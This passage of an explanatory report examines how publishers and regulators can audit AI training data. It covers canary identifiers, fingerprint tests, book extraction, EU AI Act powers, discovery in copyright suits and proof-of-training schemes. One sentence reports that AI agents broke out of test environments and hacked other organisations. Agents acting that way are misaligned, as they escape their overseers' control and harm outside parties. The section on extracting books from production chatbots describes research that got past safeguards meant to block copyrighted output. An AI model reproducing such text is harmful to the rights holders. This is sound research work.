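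### Fingerprints that nobody planted

A publisher can't add marks to text that a developer has already copied. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, look instead for the typical subjects and vocabulary of the publisher's collection. Their test needs only the model's answers. It starts with neutral or empty prompts, because questions about the publisher's subject could lead any model to produce similar text. It then varies the model's answers to create more prompts, and compares the resulting sample with the publisher's data.

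The comparison gives extra weight to distinctive words. If f is a word's share of the words in a collection and g is its share in ordinary language, then

relevance = √f · log(f / g)

A medical term that makes up 1 per cent of a clinic's records and 0.01 per cent of ordinary text has a relevance of 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46. The final score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when the two samples are similar in both subject matter and word choice. The auditor reports evidence of use if the score is confidently above 0.5.

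The researchers fine-tuned three models on medical and legal texts and tried to hide the source by paraphrasing the data or by training a second model on the fine-tuned model's knowledge, but the fingerprints mostly survived. Across the thresholds that the researchers considered stable, the test correctly flagged 95.62 per cent of the models that had used the data and wrongly flagged 4.38 per cent of the others. It also worked on a commercial OpenAI model that they had fine-tuned on 3,000 medical texts.

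These results show that a model learned from a certain kind of source, which is weaker than showing that it learned from particular documents. In one test, the clinic conversations that a model had trained on scored 0.718, while unseen conversations from the same clinic scored 0.694. The legal test separated court judgments from Delaware and Arizona, partly by words such as the states' names. A model trained on somebody else's collection of Delaware judgments might well score high too.

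The error rate comes from a few comparison datasets, so the objection to membership inference applies here too. The test is therefore better suited to deciding whose files to inspect than to proving a case.

### Extraction

If a model writes out a long passage of a newspaper article word for word, hardly anyone will believe that it did so by accident. Getting a model to reproduce its training data like this is called extraction. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a form of the rank test. If P is the set of prompts that the auditor tried and U is the set of plausible outputs, then

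false positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|

If only two words were plausible at each of 50 places in a passage, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible versions. If all versions were equally likely, an auditor who tried 1,000 prompts would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of a false match. In practice nobody can count the versions, but the calculation shows why good evidence is a long and unusual passage produced from a short prompt that doesn't give it away. A predictable continuation, such as "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4", is not evidence about a model's training data.

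Models differ greatly in which books they memorise. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent probability would reproduce the passage only about 0.5 per cent of the time. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

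Most models had memorised little of most books. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the researchers could generate an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. An average would not have shown this, because the same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, which contains both titles.

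The researchers checked for false positives by testing the Llama models on books published after the models were trained, and by testing Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books. Neither test found extractable text that was unique to the books. Phi 4 did reproduce a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but they were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama, that the model had probably learned from other sources. A rights holder therefore has to exclude quotations and standard phrases such as copyright notices before treating a match as evidence. Even then, an extracted passage doesn't show which copy the developer used, unless that copy contains distinctive errors.

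Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their makers try to prevent them from repeating copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still extracted text from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words, to avoid counting chance matches. From one model they recovered almost all of two books still in copyright. They recovered between 4 and 96 per cent of the Harry Potter book, depending on the model. Most attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised.

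Extracted text can be evidence of training, and courts may also treat it as copyright infringement. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court ruled that both the extracted text and the memorised version inside a model can infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

A model can train on a book without memorising it. Meta trained Llama models on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4 per cent of the novel from any model they tested. A court that relied on extraction alone would wrongly conclude that none of these models had trained on the book.

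A typical newspaper article is harder to extract than a novel. Banaei and colleagues found that training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more probable. If each token of a passage has a probability of one half, the chance of a model producing 50 tokens exactly is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Raising every probability by 2 per cent multiplies that chance by 1.02⁵⁰, or 2.7, so there is still no realistic chance of extracting the passage.

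A commercial chatbot may also have memorised a text but refuse to print it, or a filter may block the answer. These systems change often, so an auditor who fails to extract a text in December can't conclude much about whether it could have been extracted in June. A failed extraction therefore rarely clears a developer, although a successful one can support a claimant's case.

### A different identifier for every request

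All of these methods test whether a text was in the training data, and some also help identify its source. In principle, a publisher could also use canaries to learn how the text was collected, by giving every visitor a different one. Suppose the newspaper's server puts a new nine-digit number in the page each time it answers a request, and logs the number with the time, IP address and user-agent. On 3 March at 14:03:07, it sends an article containing 456-844-200 to a household IP address, while its robots.txt bans AI crawlers. Two years later, a newly released model ranks this number among the ten most likely of the billion possible.

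The auditor could then be almost certain that the developer trained on text descended from that one response. Unlike any test of an unmarked article, this would show that the text originally came from the newspaper's own site, the exact time and household address to which the site sent it, and that the newspaper refused crawlers at the time.

The hit would not show who ordered the request. A scraping firm may have sent it through a proxy company and later sold the text, or somebody could have read the article normally and reposted it with the number still in the code. In either case, the developer may have known nothing about the request. The newspaper could then ask the proxy company which account sent a request through that address at that second. If the company has deleted its logs or the account belongs to a reseller, the newspaper may still not learn who ordered it.

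The same evidence could support an honest developer's claim that it got the article from Common Crawl, if the number in the model matched the one the server had sent to CCBot.

The publisher would need longer numbers as its traffic grew. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100 million, it should expect 0.01 false positives from a million logged requests, but one from 100 million. Twelve-digit numbers would reduce the rate a thousandfold. The auditor should also rank each number only against numbers that the server never sent. Otherwise, if a developer had trained on fifty marked pages, genuine hits would fill the top ten and most of the fifty would fail the test.

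The biggest obstacle is that a model may not memorise the identifier. An identifier that appears in only one response will usually appear at most once in the training data, and in the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, a single copy of a 25-token trap left no detectable trace. Publishers can increase the number of copies only by making the identifier less specific.

| The server uses one identifier for each | What a hit identifies | Likely copies in the training data |
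|---|---|---|
| Request | One line in the log | One |
| Visitor, judged by software and network | One visitor's requests | Up to one for each page the visitor fetched |
| Hour | All requests in that hour | Up to one for each page the crawler fetched in that hour |

A separate identifier for each visitor works best with a declared crawler, which may fetch thousands of pages under one name. It works badly when a crawler spreads its requests over a million households, as one did on the journalists' site hosted by Qurium, because the server can't tell which requests belong together. An hourly identifier avoids this problem, but it identifies a period in the log instead of a visitor. Either kind of identifier would probably have to be a long passage to leave a measurable trace, since even 1,000 copies of a 25-token trap produced an AUC of only 0.557.

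Developers and intermediaries can weaken the scheme further, often unintentionally. If a developer collects the article several times, deduplication keeps one version and discards the other identifiers. Many sites store a finished page and send everyone the same copy so they can serve it quickly and cheaply, and they would lose some of that benefit by adding individual identifiers. Scraping firms also keep copies and sell them more than once, so the same identifier could turn up in the models of two companies that had nothing to do with the request.

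The rank test also needs token probabilities, which commercial chatbots rarely provide. Without them, the auditor would have to get the model to write out the number. A scraping firm that suspects a trap can also fetch the page twice, through two household internet connections, and delete whatever differs.

### A trial with chatbots that search the web

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* by setting up 20 live websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten details, such as a home town or a favourite food, which the server filled in differently for each visitor. The server treated requests with the same user-agent from the same network as one visitor. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites and checked which visitors' details appeared in the answers.

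The researchers got planted details from 18 of the chatbots. The server had sent some of these details to the companies' declared crawlers, as expected. Six chatbots returned details that the server had sent only to visitors posing as ordinary browsers. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, returned details sent to visitors using many different browser names, and the researchers suspect its crawler switches names to avoid detection.

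Several other chatbots, including Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen, returned details that the server had sent to Google's crawler. Those requests did come from Google's network, so the researchers concluded that the chatbots were using Google's search results. Reddit's test post also pointed to this route.

The smallest set of possible details had 4,761 values, and each site had 592 different visitors on average. A value that a chatbot invented from that set would therefore match a detail given to one of the site's visitors by chance about one time in eight. To guard against such coincidences, the researchers ignored single matches and required at least two details that had gone to the same visitor.

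Many of the chatbots used cached copies. After the researchers took half of the sites offline and added a robots.txt ban to the others, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned planted details from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning them in both cases. A publisher that adds a ban today may therefore keep seeing its text in answers without any new crawling.

The trial worked because the chatbots looked up pages while they answered, so a detail only had to survive being copied, whereas a detail in the training data has to survive filtering and leave a trace in the weights. Seiden and colleagues suggest that a longer study with more sites could look for traces of training, but the trap experiments indicate that it would need much more repetition.

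### Who can plant canaries

Canaries help only with text that a publisher releases after it starts using them. Developers already hold copies of most of the older web, and adding a canary to a 2015 article now does not change a copy made in 2020. Common Crawl has also archived many pages several times, so a developer can choose a version from before the canary was added. For existing archives, rights holders have to rely on extraction, fingerprints or membership inference, despite their weaknesses.

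Planted text can also make a site worse for its readers. Hidden passages make pages larger, and invisible characters stay in any sentence a reader copies into an email or another document. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* notes that changing the stored text at all may be unacceptable for official electronic documents. Giving every request its own identifier also lets the publisher track readers. If a reader anonymously posts a copy of an article, the publisher could use the identifier to look up the address that received it, which is a serious problem for a newspaper whose readers include its own sources.

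Small owners mostly lack the technical control that this requires. Many artists use hosting services that don't let them edit robots.txt, let alone change a page for each visitor. They also publish too little text to repeat a trap a thousand times. Cloudflare, by contrast, already sends crawlers it considers unauthorised to pages of convincing machine-written text, so it can vary what a crawler receives. A company like this could also repeat the same trap across thousands of small sites.

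A hit would show that the developer had trained on some of those sites, but not which ones. To find out more, the intermediary would need to record which visitor received which identifier and keep that record for years, because a model may come out long after the crawl. The record would include the addresses of ordinary readers as well as crawlers, so keeping it would reduce those readers' privacy.

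## Inspection and verification inside the developer

If a newspaper finds its planted number in a model, it knows that the developer trained on a copy of its page. To learn who fetched that copy, the newspaper needs files that belong to the developer or its suppliers. Regulators and courts can force a developer to open some of these files, and researchers have designed ways to check whether the files match the model.

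### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. Its mildest power, under Article 91, is to request the documentation that providers must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state a purpose and a deadline. The provider stays responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it.

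If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with outside experts if necessary. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the source code, the weights, and the machines that host the model, as well as every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators' work.

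That list does not include training data. It is open-ended, but it concerns access to the model, and a model can run without its training corpus. An official who wanted crawl logs or a contract with a scraping firm would therefore have a better argument under Article 91. Even there, *Recital 108* in the Act's preamble points to a limited role for the AI Office, which should monitor whether a provider has a copyright policy and a public summary but not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding like its articles. On a natural reading, the Commission could still ask which crawlers and suppliers a developer used.

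Under Article 93, the Commission can then request measures to comply with the Act, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines also apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that left a proxy service out of its reply could therefore be fined for the omission, even if the Act contained no rule against using the proxy.

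Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to act. Each new request restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time spent in the EU's courts. The limit could matter for older data because crawls often happen years before a model comes out.

### The first requests and their outcome

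The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the requests were less simple than their title suggests. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

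Copyright was a large part of the exercise. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. It did not name the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

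The Commission has announced no finding or fine on copyright since then. The formal proceedings that seem closest concern AI agents instead. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The questions may have encouraged some of the developers that published summaries after August, but they did not lead to any independent check of those summaries.

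The AI Office has limited staff for such checks. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Several civil society groups have urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, in an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The letter is about safety, but the same problem affects training data.

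### Complaints and whistleblowers

The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on copyright and training summaries. A separate *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts them, but only from companies that have built an AI system on the model in question. A news publisher would seem to qualify if it offers its readers a chatbot based on the model. If it only suspects the developer of copying its articles, it would not qualify, but it could still write to the AI Office informally.

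Employees have a better route in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people with a professional connection to a model provider send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected them against retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An engineer who configured a proxy account could tell the AI Office more about a disguised crawl than it could learn from any test of the model. Someone who works only for the proxy company might fall outside the tool's scope.

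The Commission is reviewing whether rights holders have adequate access to information about training data. It may propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

### Data protection authorities

Web text contains names and other personal details, so privacy law also applies to training data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has an unusually large role because many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. Companies come to the commission voluntarily, usually before they process any data, and the commission tries to change the design before launch. The number of AI cases rose significantly over those years.

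This supervision works poorly as a provenance audit. Companies that consult the regulator early have little reason to volunteer the details of an old crawl, and those that want to hide one can avoid consulting it. The Data Protection Commission distinguishes supervision from formal inquiries, in which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives it much stronger powers. In an inquiry, an authority can order a company to provide information, examine the personal data it holds, and enter its premises to inspect the computers. These powers formally allow more direct access to a corpus than the AI Act does. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into the social network X over the use of public posts to train the Grok models.

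The GDPR also gives individuals a right to ask a company for any available information about the source of their personal data. A journalist could use it to ask where a developer found articles under her name. The company has to disclose only what it knows, so this right is weakest against a developer that bought text without web addresses. Privacy regulators examine whether a company had a legal basis for processing personal data, so they may close a case without considering whether the crawler ignored robots.txt.

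### What lawsuits have opened

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, question its employees under oath, and send experts to examine its data. European courts generally order much less of this process, called discovery, so a claimant there may need good evidence of training from the start. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, lacked such evidence. In November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, recommended that the court reject the questions about training as hypothetical. He wrote in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The questions about how the chatbot uses articles in its answers could go ahead.

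In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed on a procedure for inspecting its training data during discovery. OpenAI would put the data on a secured computer in its San Francisco office, with no connection to the internet or to other machines. The authors' lawyers and experts had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but could copy only limited excerpts of the data.

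In the parallel suits by The New York Times and the Daily News, OpenAI provided two virtual machines for the publishers to search. The publishers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased their saved programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models, and they had to repeat about a week of work. The publishers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI denied losing evidence and blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested.

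The incident shows how much inspectors depend on the company they are inspecting. OpenAI built the search environment, knew how its datasets were organised and could have run the searches far faster with its own tools, as the publishers wanted. Most rights holders also could not afford this process. The Times reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024, though that figure covers the whole dispute, not just the inspection.

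Discovery can also establish that data no longer exists. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections, Books1 and Books2, which totaled 67 billion tokens, but barely described them. Researchers suspected for years that they came from pirate libraries. Filings in the authors' lawsuits eventually identified Library Genesis, one of those libraries, as a main source. They also revealed that OpenAI had deleted both collections in 2022, so an inspection of its current files could not have found them. OpenAI said it no longer used the collections, and the employees who had assembled them had left. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, which the company had argued were confidential communications with its lawyers.

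The lawsuit that Richard Kadrey and other authors brought against Meta produced evidence of deliberate concealment. The authors' lawyers said in a February 2025 filing that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries over a file-sharing network. They quoted an internal message in which a researcher described avoiding Facebook's own servers so that nobody could trace the transfers back to the company. Cooper and colleagues could extract almost nothing of Kadrey's novel from Meta's models, but internal messages showed that Meta had the pirated collections and how it had tried to hide the downloads.

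### The book records in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

*Bartz v. Anthropic* produced the most detailed public account of how an AI company acquired its data. According to the court's fair use order, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021 and at least five million files from Library Genesis that June. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey briefly contacted publishers about licences, and Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on printed books to scan.

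Outsiders could not have discovered most of this by examining Claude, Anthropic's model. Even a perfect membership test couldn't have shown that the company held both a pirated and a bought copy of a novel, and the judge treated the two copies differently.

The quality of the records also determined which authors could sue together. The judge allowed a class action over the books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, which came with catalogues. He refused one over Books3, whose files were much harder to match to titles and owners. The parties later matched the catalogues against book numbers and copyright registrations, which reduced about seven million files, many of them duplicates or unregistered works, to a list of 482,460 works. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each work on the list.

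Confidentiality orders limit what others can learn from such cases. Courts usually let each side mark documents as confidential, which restricts their use to the lawsuit. An expert who found another publisher's archive in a developer's corpus could not normally warn that publisher. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's and Meta's downloads comes from judges' opinions and from documents that the courts unsealed. If a case settles before then, the documents can stay confidential.

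### Tying a dataset to a model

An expert who searches a corpus learns what is in the files on the disk. Whether those files, and no others, produced the model is harder to establish. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a procedure that would settle it a proof of training data. This is more ambitious than the training data proof that Zhang and colleagues discuss, because it covers the whole corpus and not just one text. A verifier would go through these steps:

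1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one remains. It deposits this final hash with an outsider.
2. During training, the developer keeps a transcript: the program, the order of the data, the random numbers used, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some stretches between two checkpoints at random. It loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the data that the transcript specifies, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

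The tree of hashes lets the developer take the first step with little data. In a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, like that of Olmo 3 after deduplication, it can prove that one article belongs to the committed set by supplying 34 hashes, about a kilobyte. If the documents are sorted by hash, it can also prove that an exact text is absent by showing the two neighbouring entries between which its hash would fall. This doesn't rule out reposts with different wording. A hash deposited in advance proves that the developer hasn't altered the list since then, but not that it trained on the list.

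The third step supplies that proof, but it takes a lot of computing power and storage. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer used undeclared data in ten of them. A verifier who repeats 50 stretches has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. To reach 95 per cent, the verifier has to repeat about 260, which takes about a quarter of the original computing power. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so keeping 1,000 of them would need about two petabytes, plus space for the other data needed to resume training.

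Graphics chips also give slightly different results for the same calculation, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. An early scheme, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021), therefore accepted small differences between the repeated result and the saved checkpoint. Other researchers soon showed that a dishonest developer could fabricate a transcript that stayed within the permitted difference. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) avoided the problem by calculating with extra precision and recording how the developer's chips rounded close cases. This method reproduced training exactly on three types of graphics card, for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The OPEN-1B project, with about a billion weights, lets volunteers exactly reproduce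 individual training steps. Leading commercial models are at least hundreds of times larger.

Choi and colleagues found a check for large substitutions that needs far less computation than repeating a stretch of training. A model's memorization of a text is strongest just after training on it and fades as training continues. The verifier measures the loss on a sample of the documents assigned to one stretch, at the checkpoints before and after it. If the developer used those documents, the loss drops more than it does on other text. The check worked on GPT-2 and on saved checkpoints of the open Pythia models. But because the verifier can test only documents it knows about, a developer that used all of the declared data and mixed in a little more would usually pass.

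### Proofs that reveal nothing else

All of these checks require the verifier to see at least the part of the training data being checked. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, would avoid that. The developer would prove that weights matching one hash the verifier holds came from running a specified training program on a dataset matching another. To do this, it would convert every addition and multiplication in training into equations and produce a short file that it could, in practice, create only if all the equations held.

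Generating such proofs takes a lot of computation. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on a 4-gigabyte dataset. The data-dependent preparation took about an hour, and the rest of the proof took up to ten minutes. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) did the same for an image model with 10 million weights. Each training step on 16 images took 15 minutes to prove, but the proof was only 1.63 megabytes long and took 130 milliseconds to verify, however long the training had lasted.

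Proving the training of a language model such as Olmo 3 would take far longer. Its 5.93 trillion tokens would make about six million steps of a million tokens each. Even if each step took no longer to prove than a step of the small image model, a single machine like the one used in that experiment would need about 170 years. The larger Olmo 3 model also has 32 billion weights, more than 3,000 times as many as the image model. Faster proof systems and many machines working in parallel will reduce the time, but a thousandfold improvement would not be enough.

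Some designs need less computation but prove less. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a language model to an approved dataset without proving every training step, which makes the method practical for models with billions of weights. It saves computation by leaving out the calculation that would reveal whether the developer also used other data. A third option is secure hardware, a chip that signs a statement of which program and data it processed. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier must trust the manufacturer and the chip's protection against tampering.

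### A developer with a second dataset

Even these methods don't fully solve the completeness problem. A developer could commit to a clean dataset of licensed and openly crawled text while holding a second dataset of news articles that a supplier collected through residential proxies after publishers had refused. It could use the second dataset in several ways, each of which defeats some of the checks.

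| What the developer does with the hidden articles | A check that would catch it | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on them in place of part of the clean data | Repeating an affected stretch; a full zero-knowledge proof; often the memory test | A deposited hash; a search of the clean data |
| Mixes a few into ordinary training batches | Exact repetition of an affected stretch; a full zero-knowledge proof | The memory test; repetition with a generous tolerance |
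| Trains on them first and presents the result as the random starting point | Recomputing the starting weights from an agreed random number | Repeating later stretches |
| Continues training on them after the last declared checkpoint | Comparing the last checkpoint with the weights that serve customers | Every check of the declared run |
| Trains another model on them and has it write text for the clean dataset | Records of the other model's training | Every check of the main model's training |
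| Stores them without training on them | A search of the company's storage, purchase records or staff testimony | Every check of any model |

Extra training after the last declared checkpoint is probably the easiest way for a commercial developer to cheat. Customers see only the model's answers, so the developer could have one model checked and sell another. The Commission is better placed to catch this than most auditors, because its evaluators can demand access to the weights and the hosting machines. They could hash the weights used to serve customers and compare them with the last checkpoint. But neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation requires developers to keep a training transcript, so the evaluators may have no declared checkpoint to compare them with.

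Extra data is harder to detect inside a generated dataset. If a model trained on the hidden articles rewrites them, the generated dataset contains only the rewritten versions, and the developer can truthfully prove that it trained on that dataset. Verifiers would also have to examine the rewriting model and every model that supplied data to it. None of these methods can detect articles that the developer only stores, although keeping them can itself be unlawful, as in *Bartz*.

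The newspaper's planted numbers can help check the developer's disclosure from the outside. If one of them ranks among the ten most likely of a billion in the released model, but an expert can't find it in the disclosed dataset, the disclosure is almost certainly incomplete. Finding no such number doesn't prove the disclosure is complete, however many are tested. A court setting up an inspection could ask publishers for their identifiers first and keep them secret from the developer until the search is over.

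### From verified data to the collection path

A dataset could pass every check without showing how the developer got a newspaper article, because the same text produces the same hash no matter who fetched it. The developer can record the collection method and hash it together with the article. This prevents the developer from changing the record later unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the record was true when the developer wrote it.

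Evidence about the fetching therefore has to come from business records and from people.

| Evidence | Who is likely to hold it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler logs | The developer or its scraping supplier | Which pages the crawler requested, when, and under what name |
| Contracts with data sellers | Both parties | Who collected the text and whether the buyer asked about opt-outs |
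| Invoices and account logs from proxy companies | The proxy company, any reseller, and the customer's finance department | Who paid for household connections, how much traffic they used, and perhaps which sites they visited |
| Testimony | Current and former staff | Who chose to use proxies and whether a site's refusal was the reason |

Proxy companies usually charge by the gigabyte, so their invoices, which are easy to overlook, show the scale of a crawl even after the logs have gone. If a developer bought 50 terabytes of residential traffic in a year and the average page was 100 kilobytes, it could have fetched about 500 million pages. That would be hard to reconcile with a public statement that it collects data only with a declared crawler. The invoices wouldn't show which newspapers, if any, it had crawled, and the developer might have used the traffic for something else, such as checking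 advertisements in different countries. Testimony could explain what the traffic was for. In *Bartz* and the Meta case, emails and messages between employees gave the reasons for choices recorded in the files.

### Who can compel evidence across borders

The Commission's requests can reach most providers outside the EU, because they must appoint a representative there who can answer for them. But Article 91 applies only to the provider of the model. If the articles came from a scraping firm that used a proxy company's network, the Commission can ask the developer for its contracts but cannot use Article 91 to question the other two companies. A data protection authority can investigate companies further along the chain, because the GDPR applies to any company that handles personal data within its scope, including scraping firms such as Oxylabs, which is based in Lithuania.

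American courts can order a company in a lawsuit to produce documents under its control wherever it stores them, and can demand documents from other companies in the United States. For a proxy company abroad that is not part of the case, the claimant usually has to send a request through the foreign country's courts under the Hague Evidence Convention. Many countries refuse or restrict requests for broad pre-trial disclosure. The process can take months, and proxy companies may delete their logs sooner, so a claimant should ask for logs to be preserved before arguing over who must produce them.

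European publishers can use American discovery too. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets someone involved in a foreign case ask an American court to order a person or company in its district to provide evidence. A German newspaper could in principle use it to obtain crawl records from a developer in California, although judges may refuse or narrow the request. The newspaper would still have to convince the German court that European law applies to copying that took place in America. Szpunar's opinion treats that question as separate from whether training involves copying.

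Evidence is also hard to share between the institutions that can obtain it. The Commission may disclose business secrets from its proceedings only under strict conditions, which mainly serve the accused company's right to defend itself. A publisher has no general right to see the file, so it might learn that the Commission had fined a developer but not whether its own articles were involved. In the other direction, a publisher's lawyers may have seen the crawl logs under an American confidentiality order but can't give them to the Commission.

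Reddit's lawsuit over scraped search results shows how widely the evidence can be scattered. Its complaint places SerpApi in Texas and Oxylabs in Lithuania, and describes AWMProxy as a former Russian botnet. A New York court can readily demand records from SerpApi, and can order Oxylabs to produce them if it has jurisdiction over the company. AWMProxy's records may be out of reach even if Reddit wins.
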